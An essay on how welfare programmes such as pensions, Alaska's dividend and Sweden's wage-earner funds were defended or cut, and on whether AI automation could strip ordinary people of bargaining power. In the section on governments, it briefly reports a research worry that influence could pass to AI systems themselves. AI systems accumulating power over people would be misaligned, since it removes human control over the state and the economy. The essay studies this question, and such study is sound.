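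Thatcher's most effective pension cut was also hard to see, because no pensioner's cheque shrank. From 1980 the basic state pension rose only with prices, whereas before it had risen with wages when they grew faster. The pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings in 1980 to about a sixth in 2008. Since 2011 the "triple lock" has normally raised it by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%, which has reversed part of the fall.

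In 1985 Thatcher's ministers proposed abolishing SERPS, an additional state pension based on earnings. Employers and insurers joined the unions in objecting, and the government settled for making SERPS much less generous. The government could cut further than Reagan had because SERPS had existed only since 1978, so hardly anyone was living on it yet. Closing an old pay-as-you-go system is harder because one generation of workers has to fund current retirees' pensions while saving for its own.

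The Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme disputed Pierson's broader claim that the welfare state had proved resilient. In a 2003 study of 18 rich countries, they found deep cuts since the 1970s in sickness, work-accident and unemployment benefits. Such cuts were less likely when left-wing parties governed. Their figures left out old-age pensions, so Pierson's theory may explain pensions better than it explains benefits for people of working age, which usually go to fewer people and don't last 20 years.

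### How Social Security organised its own defenders

Social Security was designed from the start to be politically hard to scrap. Franklin Roosevelt said that because workers paid contributions, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". The contributions don't create a contract, and in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could change or withdraw the benefits. But people who have paid in for 40 years believe they have earned their pension, and politicians have to take that belief into account.

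In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security also made older people better able to defend it. In the 1950s they were less politically active than the middle-aged. By the 1990s they voted and gave money to campaigns at higher rates. The programme had given them an income, free time for politics and a shared interest to protect. Groups such as AARP, the large American lobby for older people, also had a reason to recruit them.

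Older people vote in large numbers in many countries, so high turnout alone proves little. Campbell's best evidence is that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to contact officials about Social Security, presumably because they depended on it more, whereas richer people usually do more of almost everything in politics. Pensioners also became much more active when politicians threatened the programme, as in the early 1980s.

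Pensioners can block changes that most experts consider sensible. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance for older Americans, to cover catastrophic medical bills, and charged better-off pensioners extra for it. In Chicago, angry pensioners surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, one of the law's main backers. Congress repealed most of the law in 1989, before many people had benefited from it.

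Poor families had no comparable organisation when Congress ended their main cash benefit in 1996. Congress replaced it with a fixed grant to the states of about $16.5 billion a year, and inflation has since cut the grant's real value by roughly half.

### How governments raised pension ages anyway

Denmark has gone further than almost any other country in raising its pension age, by giving people a long time to prepare. Under a 2006 agreement between the main parties, the pension age follows life expectancy, and parliament votes on the next step every five years. In May 2025, when the age was 67 and increases to 68 and 69 were already law, parliament voted 81–21 to raise it to 70 in 2040. The change affects only people born after 1970, who were then 54 or younger.

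Even this system still depends on political support. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said in 2024 that the retirement age couldn't keep rising automatically for ever. Since 2022 Denmark has also let people with very long careers retire up to three years early, which partly addresses the complaint that builders and cleaners can't work until 70.

France's 2023 pension reform gave people far less notice. The law passed in spring, and in September the minimum retirement age began to rise from 62 towards 64, by three months for each later year of birth. More than a million people marched against it. The government lacked a reliable majority, so it used a constitutional power to pass the law without a final vote in the National Assembly, and then survived a no-confidence motion by nine votes.

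That left the reform with few defenders. In October 2025 a new prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, offered to suspend it so that the Socialists would not bring down the government, and parliament put the suspension into the 2026 social security budget. *Who is affected by France's pension reform suspension* (Lilley, 2026) reports that the suspension began in September 2026 and lasts until early 2028. RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) reports that the head of the state pension fund expected nearly 70,000 extra people to retire in 2026 as a result. Whoever wins the 2027 presidential election will therefore decide what happens next.

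On November 16, 2026 the French Senate, where the right has a majority, voted to restore the 2023 reform. Public Sénat's *Budget de la sécu* (2026) calls the vote symbolic, because the government wants to keep the reform suspended until the election. In the same debate, senators unanimously rejected the government's plan to save €5.5 billion by raising pensions above €1,260 a month by less than inflation, according to 24matins' *Retraites* (2026). Most senators were thus willing to make future pensioners wait longer, but none would slow the rise in current pensioners' incomes.

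The senators then looked for a less obvious way to recover some of the money. Their finance committee wanted to abolish a tax allowance worth 10% of a person's pension. Jacquot (2026) reports in *Budget 2027* that the Senate rejected this on November 24 but lowered the cap on the allowance to €1,000. A single pensioner on €40,000 a year would pay tax on an extra €3,000. The pension would still rise with inflation, so the loss would show up only on the tax bill.

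None of this was settled by early December. The Assembly had rejected the social security budget almost unanimously in October (Boursorama's *L'Assemblée rejette à la quasi-unanimité le budget de la "Sécu"* (2026)), and a committee of both houses failed to reach an agreement on November 26. The bill then had to go back to the Assembly and the Senate, according to LCP's *Budget de la Sécu*.

Pierre Moscovici, a former head of the Cour des comptes, opposes the higher minimum age of 64 but thinks France needs a reform. Yehaiten (2026), in *Retraite à 64 ans*, reports that Moscovici would rather make people contribute for longer, as a 2014 law did, because he considers that less brutal. A longer contribution period is also less visible than a higher minimum age. The 2014 law requires 43 years of contributions from people born in 1973 or later, so a graduate who starts work at 23 can't normally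 get a full pension until 66, unless some years of study count. That is two years later than the minimum age that a million people protested against in the streets.

### Alaska's dividend

For three decades, Alaska's dividend looked secure. A 1982 law set the amount by a formula based on the fund's average earnings, and legislators followed it. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's earnings on government.

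Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the dividend formula obliged the state to pay. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The state constitution generally forbids setting aside revenue for a particular purpose in advance, so the legislature has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

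The 1982 formula is still law, but legislators no longer follow it. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings for its general budget, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for the same money. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won election in 2018 on a promise of full dividends, but the legislature mostly refused to pay for them. The payment rose from $992 in 2020 to $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive.

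In 2026 nearly 600,000 Alaskans each received a $1,000 dividend plus $200 for energy costs, according to the Office of the Alaska Governor's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, or more than $3,000 in today's money. The fund has done much better than the dividend because Alaska's constitution bars the legislature from spending the fund's principal.

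Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and cutting the dividend has let it avoid introducing either. A $1,000 cut costs a person on $20,000 a year 5% of their income and a person on $200,000 only 0.5%. Keithley (2026) argues against the cuts on these grounds in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. The richest fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income in 2024, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth, according to figures Keithley cites. An Alaskan family of four received $4,800 from the dividend in 2026, more than three times the middle fifth's average.

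### What happens if politicians do nothing

Alaska's dividend was popular, but it needed a new decision every year. US Social Security pensions continue without a new law, and since 1975 they have risen automatically with prices, so anyone who wants to cut them has to win a vote in Congress and take the blame.

Payments that continue automatically can still lose most of their value to inflation, as Iran's did. The government set them at 455,000 rials a month per person in 2010, then worth about $45, and kept them there for more than a decade. In 2014 President Hassan Rouhani asked better-off Iranians to give up the money voluntarily, but about 73 million people, or 95% of the population, signed up to keep it. The government couldn't cut the payments openly, but by 2022 prices had risen roughly tenfold, so the original payment had lost about nine-tenths of its value.

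| Programme | If politicians did nothing | How people lost out |
|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | Pensions rose with prices | Higher pension age, with 17 years' notice |
| British basic pension after 1980 | It rose with prices | It fell behind wages |
| French 35-hour week | The law stayed in force | Cheaper and easier overtime |
| Iran's transfer | The same number of rials | Inflation |
| Alaska's dividend after 2017 | No payment | Smaller amounts in most years |
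| US monthly child payments, 2021 | Payments stopped | Congress didn't renew them |

The child payments in the last row reached the families of about 60 million children. From July to December 2021, most parents received $250 or $300 a month per child under an enlarged child tax credit that Congress had approved for only one year. The Senate did not extend the credit, so tens of millions of families lost the money without a vote to repeal it.

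Automatic rules can also cut a programme. Sweden's pension system has a "brake" that slows the growth of pensions when the system's liabilities exceed its assets. It contributed to pension cuts in 2010 and 2011, after the financial crisis. Parliament changed the calculation to spread the cuts over more years, and the government lowered pensioners' taxes. Politicians couldn't blame the formula for long, because voters knew that parliament could change it.

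Social Security will soon face the same problem. The Trustees expect its retirement fund to run out in 2032, and pensions will then fall by 22% unless a majority in Congress votes to prevent it. Until now, opponents have needed a majority to cut pensions.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closer than any other democracy to moving the ownership of its large companies to workers. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the trade union federation LO, proposed that firms above a certain size should issue new shares each year worth 20% of their profits. The shares would go to funds that the unions controlled. If annual profits are a fraction *r* of the value of a firm's shares, the funds' stake after *n* years is

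1 − 1/(1 + 0.2*r*)^*n*

With profits of 10%, the funds would own half of each firm after 35 years. Owners would keep their existing shares, but their percentage stake would shrink every year.

LO adopted the plan in 1976, and the Social Democrats lost that year's election after 44 years in government, though the dispute over nuclear power also hurt them. They returned to office in 1982 and passed a far weaker version, which created five funds in 1984. The funds bought shares on the market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and no fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. Tens of thousands of people, including business owners, still marched through Stockholm against the plan in October 1983. The finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was responsible for defending the policy in parliament, but a photographer caught him writing a rude verse about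 it during the debate.

The funds stopped receiving new money after 1990, when they owned only a few per cent of the Swedish stock market. A centre-right government won the 1991 election, abolished them and put much of their money into research foundations. There was little protest. The funds paid part of their return into the pension system, so no worker received a payment that visibly came from them, while every large shareholder knew what Meidner's plan would have cost. They also existed for less than a decade, so people had little time to start relying on them.

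Swedes didn't reject all public ownership of shares. The state's pension funds held shares before 1984 and still do, and since the 1990s part of each worker's pension contributions has gone into an individual investment account. These funds and accounts are meant to pay pensions, not give unions control of companies. Workers get a yearly statement of what they have built up.

### Does it help to cover everyone?

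Korpi and Palme made the best-known argument for broad programmes in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998). They argued that countries which aim benefits at the poor redistribute less, because the middle class won't pay for programmes it doesn't use. Suppose one country spends 2% of national income on benefits for the poor alone, while another spends 10% on benefits for everyone, and 30% of that reaches the poor. The poor get 2% of national income in the first country and 3% in the second.

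Their evidence came from 11 rich countries, mostly in the 1980s, and later studies have only partly confirmed their findings. *Progress for the Poor* (2011), by the sociologist Lane Kenworthy, found that the link between broad benefits and greater redistribution had largely disappeared by the 2000s. *Paradoxes of Social Policy* (2015), by David Brady and Amie Bostic, tested the theory again with more countries. It found less poverty where transfers were larger and more universal, as Korpi and Palme would expect. But countries that targeted the poor did not have smaller transfers or more poverty, though their people showed less support for redistribution.

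Broad coverage probably helps a programme survive, but it isn't enough. Alaska's dividend covers nearly every resident, and the 2021 child payments reached most families with children. Targeted programmes can also last. Australia means-tests its state pension, but mainly to exclude the rich, and well over half of older people receive it. People can also feel they have earned a benefit without paying contributions. Denmark's basic pension is funded from general taxes and depends on years of residence, and it remains secure even as the pension age rises.

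These cases can't show how much each feature matters, since pensions tend to have several at once. They also leave out most of the failures. Richard Nixon's plan to guarantee a minimum income to families with children passed the House of Representatives in 1970 but failed in the Senate. Swiss voters rejected a basic income in 2016, with 77% against. A programme that passes already has unusually strong support, which may explain both its generous rules and its survival. A new dividend that copied Social Security's rules would not automatically have a group of defenders as large as Social Security's 50 million pensioners.

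## Who can defend each channel when few people own the AI

American pensioners and French workers on a 35-hour week have defended their programmes for decades, in countries where employers needed workers and governments relied largely on taxes paid by ordinary people. If AI ends that dependence and its profits go to a few owners, people could lose the means to defend these programmes just as they come to rely on them more.

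### What a strike costs the owners

After the 25% productivity gain, the 75 workers in the example economy produce $187,500 of output a week. They earn $112,500 of it and the owners keep $75,000. If everyone strikes for a week, each worker loses $1,500 and the owners lose their $75,000.

Now suppose output is the same, but the labour share has fallen to 5%, the machines run unattended, and each worker adds only $125 a week to output, which equals their wage. A strike lowers weekly output by $9,375, but the owners save the same amount in wages, so the strike costs them nothing and they can wait as long as they like.

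Rising wages did more than strikes to reduce working hours, but wages rose partly because workers were hard to replace. A worker who can threaten to quit has some of a striker's power, though both threats work only if the employer needs the worker.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can replace workers with AI. No economy has yet automated enough work to test this inference. The closest evidence is that people in occupations more exposed to AI work longer hours, which Jiang and colleagues attribute partly to a weaker bargaining position.

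AI could give some workers more bargaining power. If it did everything in a hospital except nursing, a nurses' strike would stop more treatment than it does today. But the nurses' union would bargain for nurses, and a translator with no clients left has no work to withhold. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec and colleagues point out that the ability to work is widely spread because everyone has one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit. Bargaining power that comes from ownership is therefore likely to belong to far fewer people than bargaining power that comes from work.

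The owners might even be able to hold a strike of their own. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho imagines AI companies cutting off a country's access to essential software, which would be equivalent to a national strike. He presents this as part of an unlikely but catastrophic scenario. It requires a few firms to control software that has no good substitute, so he considers competition policy a critical safeguard.

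### When governments stop living on wages

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument from employers to governments. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten leaders' hold on power through elections or revolt. A government that taxes engineers has a reason to fund universities. If AI does the engineering, educating people no longer raises revenue, and Drago and Laine expect governments to spend less on it. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that researchers have described in countries rich in oil or minerals.

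In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest that when rich countries' budgets start to look like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia, the curse is taking hold. Norway is an awkward example, because it depends heavily on oil and still treats its citizens very well.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them as taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials. People in these roles can refuse to cooperate, as when a soldier refuses to fire on a crowd. If AI takes over these roles, elections could continue but politicians could have less to fear from ignoring the results. Drago and Laine worry mainly about the people who control AI, but Kulveit and colleagues also worry that influence will pass to the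 AI systems themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "absolute" disempowerment, in which people can't afford basic necessities, from "relative" disempowerment, in which they may live well on a basic income or on shares but have little influence over the economy or the state. People could therefore receive a full dividend this year but have no way to insist on one next year.

Both works rely on incentives and historical comparisons rather than measurements of AI's political effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions change slowly, so governments may not do what their incentives suggest.

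### The evidence from oil states

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine take this comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt.

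Economists and political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. Most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined eventually became more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that countries without much oil became democracies faster, but only from around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year became democracies at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, the rest did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times their rate if the threshold is $500.

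Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. In the 1970s governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, and rulers could then use the money to fund patronage and lower taxes. This explanation fits the timing well, although much else in world politics changed then too.

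In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviews the research and sees robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combines the results of earlier studies and also finds a negative link between oil and democracy, which varies with region and institutions.

Evidence from resource-rich countries points to a loss of political power more than a fall in living standards. In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Smith (2013) studied countries that discovered major resources after 1950. The discoveries raised incomes and education and reduced infant deaths, but weakened democratic institutions. These results count against Drago and Laine's prediction that governments will stop investing in people who don't generate revenue. They fit much better with what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which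 people lose influence even as their living standards rise.

Established democracies have mostly escaped the political damage from oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that discovered oil with weighted averages of similar countries that didn't. Oil harmed democracy in the long run in most of the 12, but not in those that were already highly democratic. Norway, the best-known example, had a stable democracy, an honest bureaucracy and an active press before it found oil, according to the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, quoted by Drago and Laine. In Guyana, where large-scale production began in 2019, Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics.

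No oil state has replaced its whole workforce, army and civil service with machines. Norwegians still work, join unions and pay most of the taxes. The Gulf monarchies come closer to an automated economy because foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Their citizens receive secure government jobs and benefits but have little political power. Drago and Laine add that AI, unlike oil, doesn't run out, so it doesn't give rulers the same reason to develop the rest of the economy.

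The oil evidence also shows a risk in public ownership. Private companies currently own the leading AI systems, much as they controlled oil before the 1970s. A government that took half the shares in these AI companies and spent the returns would need less tax from its citizens, like the oil states after 1980. Norway limits this risk by capping what the government may spend from its fund. A government could also pay the money to citizens and then tax some of it back, as researchers at the Center for Global Development have proposed for oil countries. It would then still have to persuade citizens to pay the tax.

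### Hours, pensions, cash and shares

Inspectors can't visit every workplace, so enforcing an hours limit depends on employees complaining, and few will complain if software could take their job next month. Baker notes that an American employer can generally fire someone who refuses overtime unless a union contract forbids it. A limit that keeps pay the same also gives employers another reason to automate. But as wages shrink, employers have less to lose from a shorter week.

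Pensioners already vote in large numbers, and their votes don't depend on having a job. Pay-as-you-go pensions are vulnerable because they rely on wage contributions, but pensioners could probably get money from general taxation instead, as French and Italian pensioners already do. But Social Security's political strength comes partly from people's belief that they have earned their pensions. That belief might fade if most of the money came from taxes on AI companies, particularly among young people who never had the chance to contribute.

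Direct transfers reach more voters than any other channel, but somebody has to keep approving them, or at least not cut them. Drago and Laine also object that a country that taxes its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that don't. This is plausible, since income that owners reinvest makes the next generation of AI more powerful, but higher taxes don't always make a country fall behind. Taxes are about a quarter of GDP in the United States and well over 40% in Denmark and France, and all three have remained rich.

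Shares give their owners legal rights to dividends and usually to votes, but a company can weaken those rights by issuing new shares. Suppose a public fund owns 10 of a company's 100 shares. If the company issues 100 new shares to other investors, the fund's stake drops from 10% to 5%. The fund loses half its voting power even if the new investors pay a fair price, and it loses money too if they pay less.

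Companies can also rewrite their promises to share profits. OpenAI's original structure capped investors' returns, with profits above the cap meant to benefit the world. When Drago and Laine were writing, the company was already trying to remove the cap. It completed its restructuring in October 2025 and replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to its non-profit parent. If AI profits become enormous, the public benefit will depend on how much the non-profit's shares earn and how it spends the money.

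Governments can seize shares or savings. In 2008 Argentina took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion. In 2010 Hungary told people that they would lose future state pension rights if they kept their private accounts, and nearly all of the about three million savers gave up their accounts. Foreign shares carry a separate risk, because the company's home government could freeze them in a dispute.

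Of the four channels, ownership probably has the strongest legal protection, while pensions have the strongest political support. Nobody has tested either in an economy where most people's work has little value.

### The case that people would keep their power

Baker thinks familiar institutions can share the gains and that current politics is the main obstacle. About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s and 1960s, but just over 6% do now. Baker blames the law more than technology for this decline. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let states ban contracts that require everyone a union represents to pay towards its costs, and employers who illegally fire union organisers face trivial penalties. Unions have declined much less in Canada, which has a similar economy and has used the same technologies. Baker would copy Canada's rule that an arbitrator can impose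 a first contract when an employer refuses to negotiate seriously.

The Canadian comparison is good evidence that law affects bargaining power, although private-sector union coverage in Canada has also fallen, from about a fifth of employees in the late 1990s to about 15%. But the comparison doesn't show what would happen if employers no longer needed most workers. An arbitrator can make a company sign a contract with its staff, but an ordinary contract doesn't make the company hire anyone new. Baker doubts that AI will cause an unusual productivity boom. His remedies could work well if he's right, but they would help only the people who still had jobs if AI took over most of them.

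Baker's argument also gives workers little reason to wait. He expects any pro-worker law to face "an enormous uphill battle" in Congress today, when American employers still depend on about 150 million workers. Passing one is unlikely to get easier once employers need fewer workers.

Voters would still far outnumber owners. The richest tenth of Americans own 93% of all shares, according to Noema, so the other nine-tenths could gain from a tax on profits. But ownership is already this concentrated, and the majority hasn't voted to change it. Many people dislike taxes in general or care more about other issues, and wealthy owners can spend heavily on campaigns and lobbying.

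Pensioners are the strongest evidence that people can have political power without working. They pay little payroll tax and can't strike, yet few groups have defended their benefits more successfully. Displaced workers could organise in the same way, especially if a regular payment gave them an income and time for politics. But pensioners have succeeded in societies where governments still needed workers, and where most workers had a reason to support pensions because they expected to retire.

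Owners may also want to pay. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned billionaires that they will get a bad tax "designed by a mob" if they don't support a good one, Fortune (2026) reported in January. There is some historical evidence that fear of unrest produces welfare. Carvalho argues that rich countries built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, and Eibl and Hertog explain Oman's case similarly.

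The payment would also take a smaller share of profits as the economy grew. In the example economy with a 5% labour share, a 20% tax on profits pays every adult about $16,000 a year. If output then doubled, a 10% tax would pay the same amount. Owners who wanted only to prevent unrest could keep the payment at $16,000, however rich they became.

Drago and Laine doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people for long. A ruler who shares money under threat can return to repression later, and AI surveillance and cheap drones may make revolt much harder. Carvalho goes further, arguing that elites would have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer depended on other people. There is historical evidence that rulers and elites make concessions when they feel threatened, but the claim that AI will remove the threat is a forecast. It may underestimate how many soldiers, engineers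 and officials a government would still have to trust.

### OpenAI's voluntary pilots and unspecified fund

OpenAI's proposals rely heavily on owners' willingness to share. OpenAI suggests trials of a 32-hour week but doesn't explain what would make employers keep the shorter week after the trials end. Government incentives could persuade some firms, as they have in South Korea. OpenAI also proposes no way to enforce the larger retirement contributions and bonuses it asks of employers.

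*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a reason why voluntary sharing may fall short even if it would benefit employers as a group. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and the whole sector loses sales. Suppose one of ten equal firms lays off workers, who then spend $10,000 less in the sector. That firm loses only about $1,000 of sales, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for the group.

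In the model, giving workers a share of profits reduces the problem, because they spend some of that money in the sector. But most of the benefit goes to rival firms, so each employer would prefer that its competitors shared their profits instead. An agreement between one firm and its staff can't solve this. The model doesn't cover working hours, but a four-day week at full pay would face a similar difficulty if the employer bore the cost and other firms got much of the benefit.

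OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund could be much stronger than its employer schemes, because a law could make companies contribute, but OpenAI hasn't specified what they would contribute. Altman's earlier proposal was more definite. Noema reports that he suggested companies above a certain size pay 2.5% of their market value in shares each year. A fund that never sold any would own about 22% of each company after 10 years and half after 28. That is slower than Sanders's one-time 50% tax but faster than Meidner's plan would have been with profits of 10%.

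Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, dismissed OpenAI's proposals as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, but publishing the proposals also lets critics hold the company to them. OpenAI received more than 400 responses and in June was reviewing applicants for research grants. Its intentions would be better tested by whether it supports a specific law that sets a contribution rate.

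### Making the rules before the money arrives

If workers' leverage is going to shrink, they should use it while they still have it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that an economy with very fast growth and extreme inequality could be "very hard to unstick". The oil evidence also favours acting early, since Norway had strong institutions before the money arrived, and Masi and Ricciuti found no harm in countries that were already highly democratic. But something else about these countries may have protected them, so their experience doesn't prove that a new law passed in time would work equally well.

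The main difficulty is political timing. In the usual academic account, conflict over automation begins only after workers have lost jobs or pay, when their bargaining position is already weaker. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of parties in 33 parliaments, argues that this account is too narrow because the politics of AI is about more than compensating people for losses. Still, voters may be reluctant to pay now for protection against losses that haven't happened.

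Parliaments could get around this by passing laws that take effect only when conditions change. OpenAI's paper includes safety nets that start automatically (The Next Web, 2026). A similar rule for ownership could require companies to issue shares to a public fund if the labour share fell below, say, 45%. The companies would pay nothing until then, so they might object less. But they could still lobby to repeal the rule before it took effect. Parliament could also weaken it afterwards, as Sweden's did with its automatic pension brake as soon as the brake hurt pensioners.

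It makes sense to begin with the measures that take longest to build, such as a public fund, which needs years to acquire a meaningful stake. Stronger unions could also help defend the other channels. Drago and Laine would go further and develop technologies that keep people economically useful, so that people don't have to depend on redistribution. If these technologies can compete with full automation, they would preserve more of people's bargaining power than any transfer could.

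A constitution could protect the money from a later government. Amending the US Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a protected dividend would be extremely hard to abolish, but also to create. Alaska's constitution protects only its fund's principal, and politicians have cut the dividend, so an amendment would have to cover the payment as well as the fund. Individually owned shares would already have some protection, because the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, though Congress could still tax the shares. By contrast, the Supreme Court has ruled that Congress can withdraw Social Security benefits.

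Constitutional rights depend on officials who obey the courts and on police and soldiers who refuse illegal orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over part of their work. Amodei thinks existing legal protections are not fully equipped for the danger, and he wants new rules to make autonomous weapons and the systems that direct them respond to court orders and legislation.
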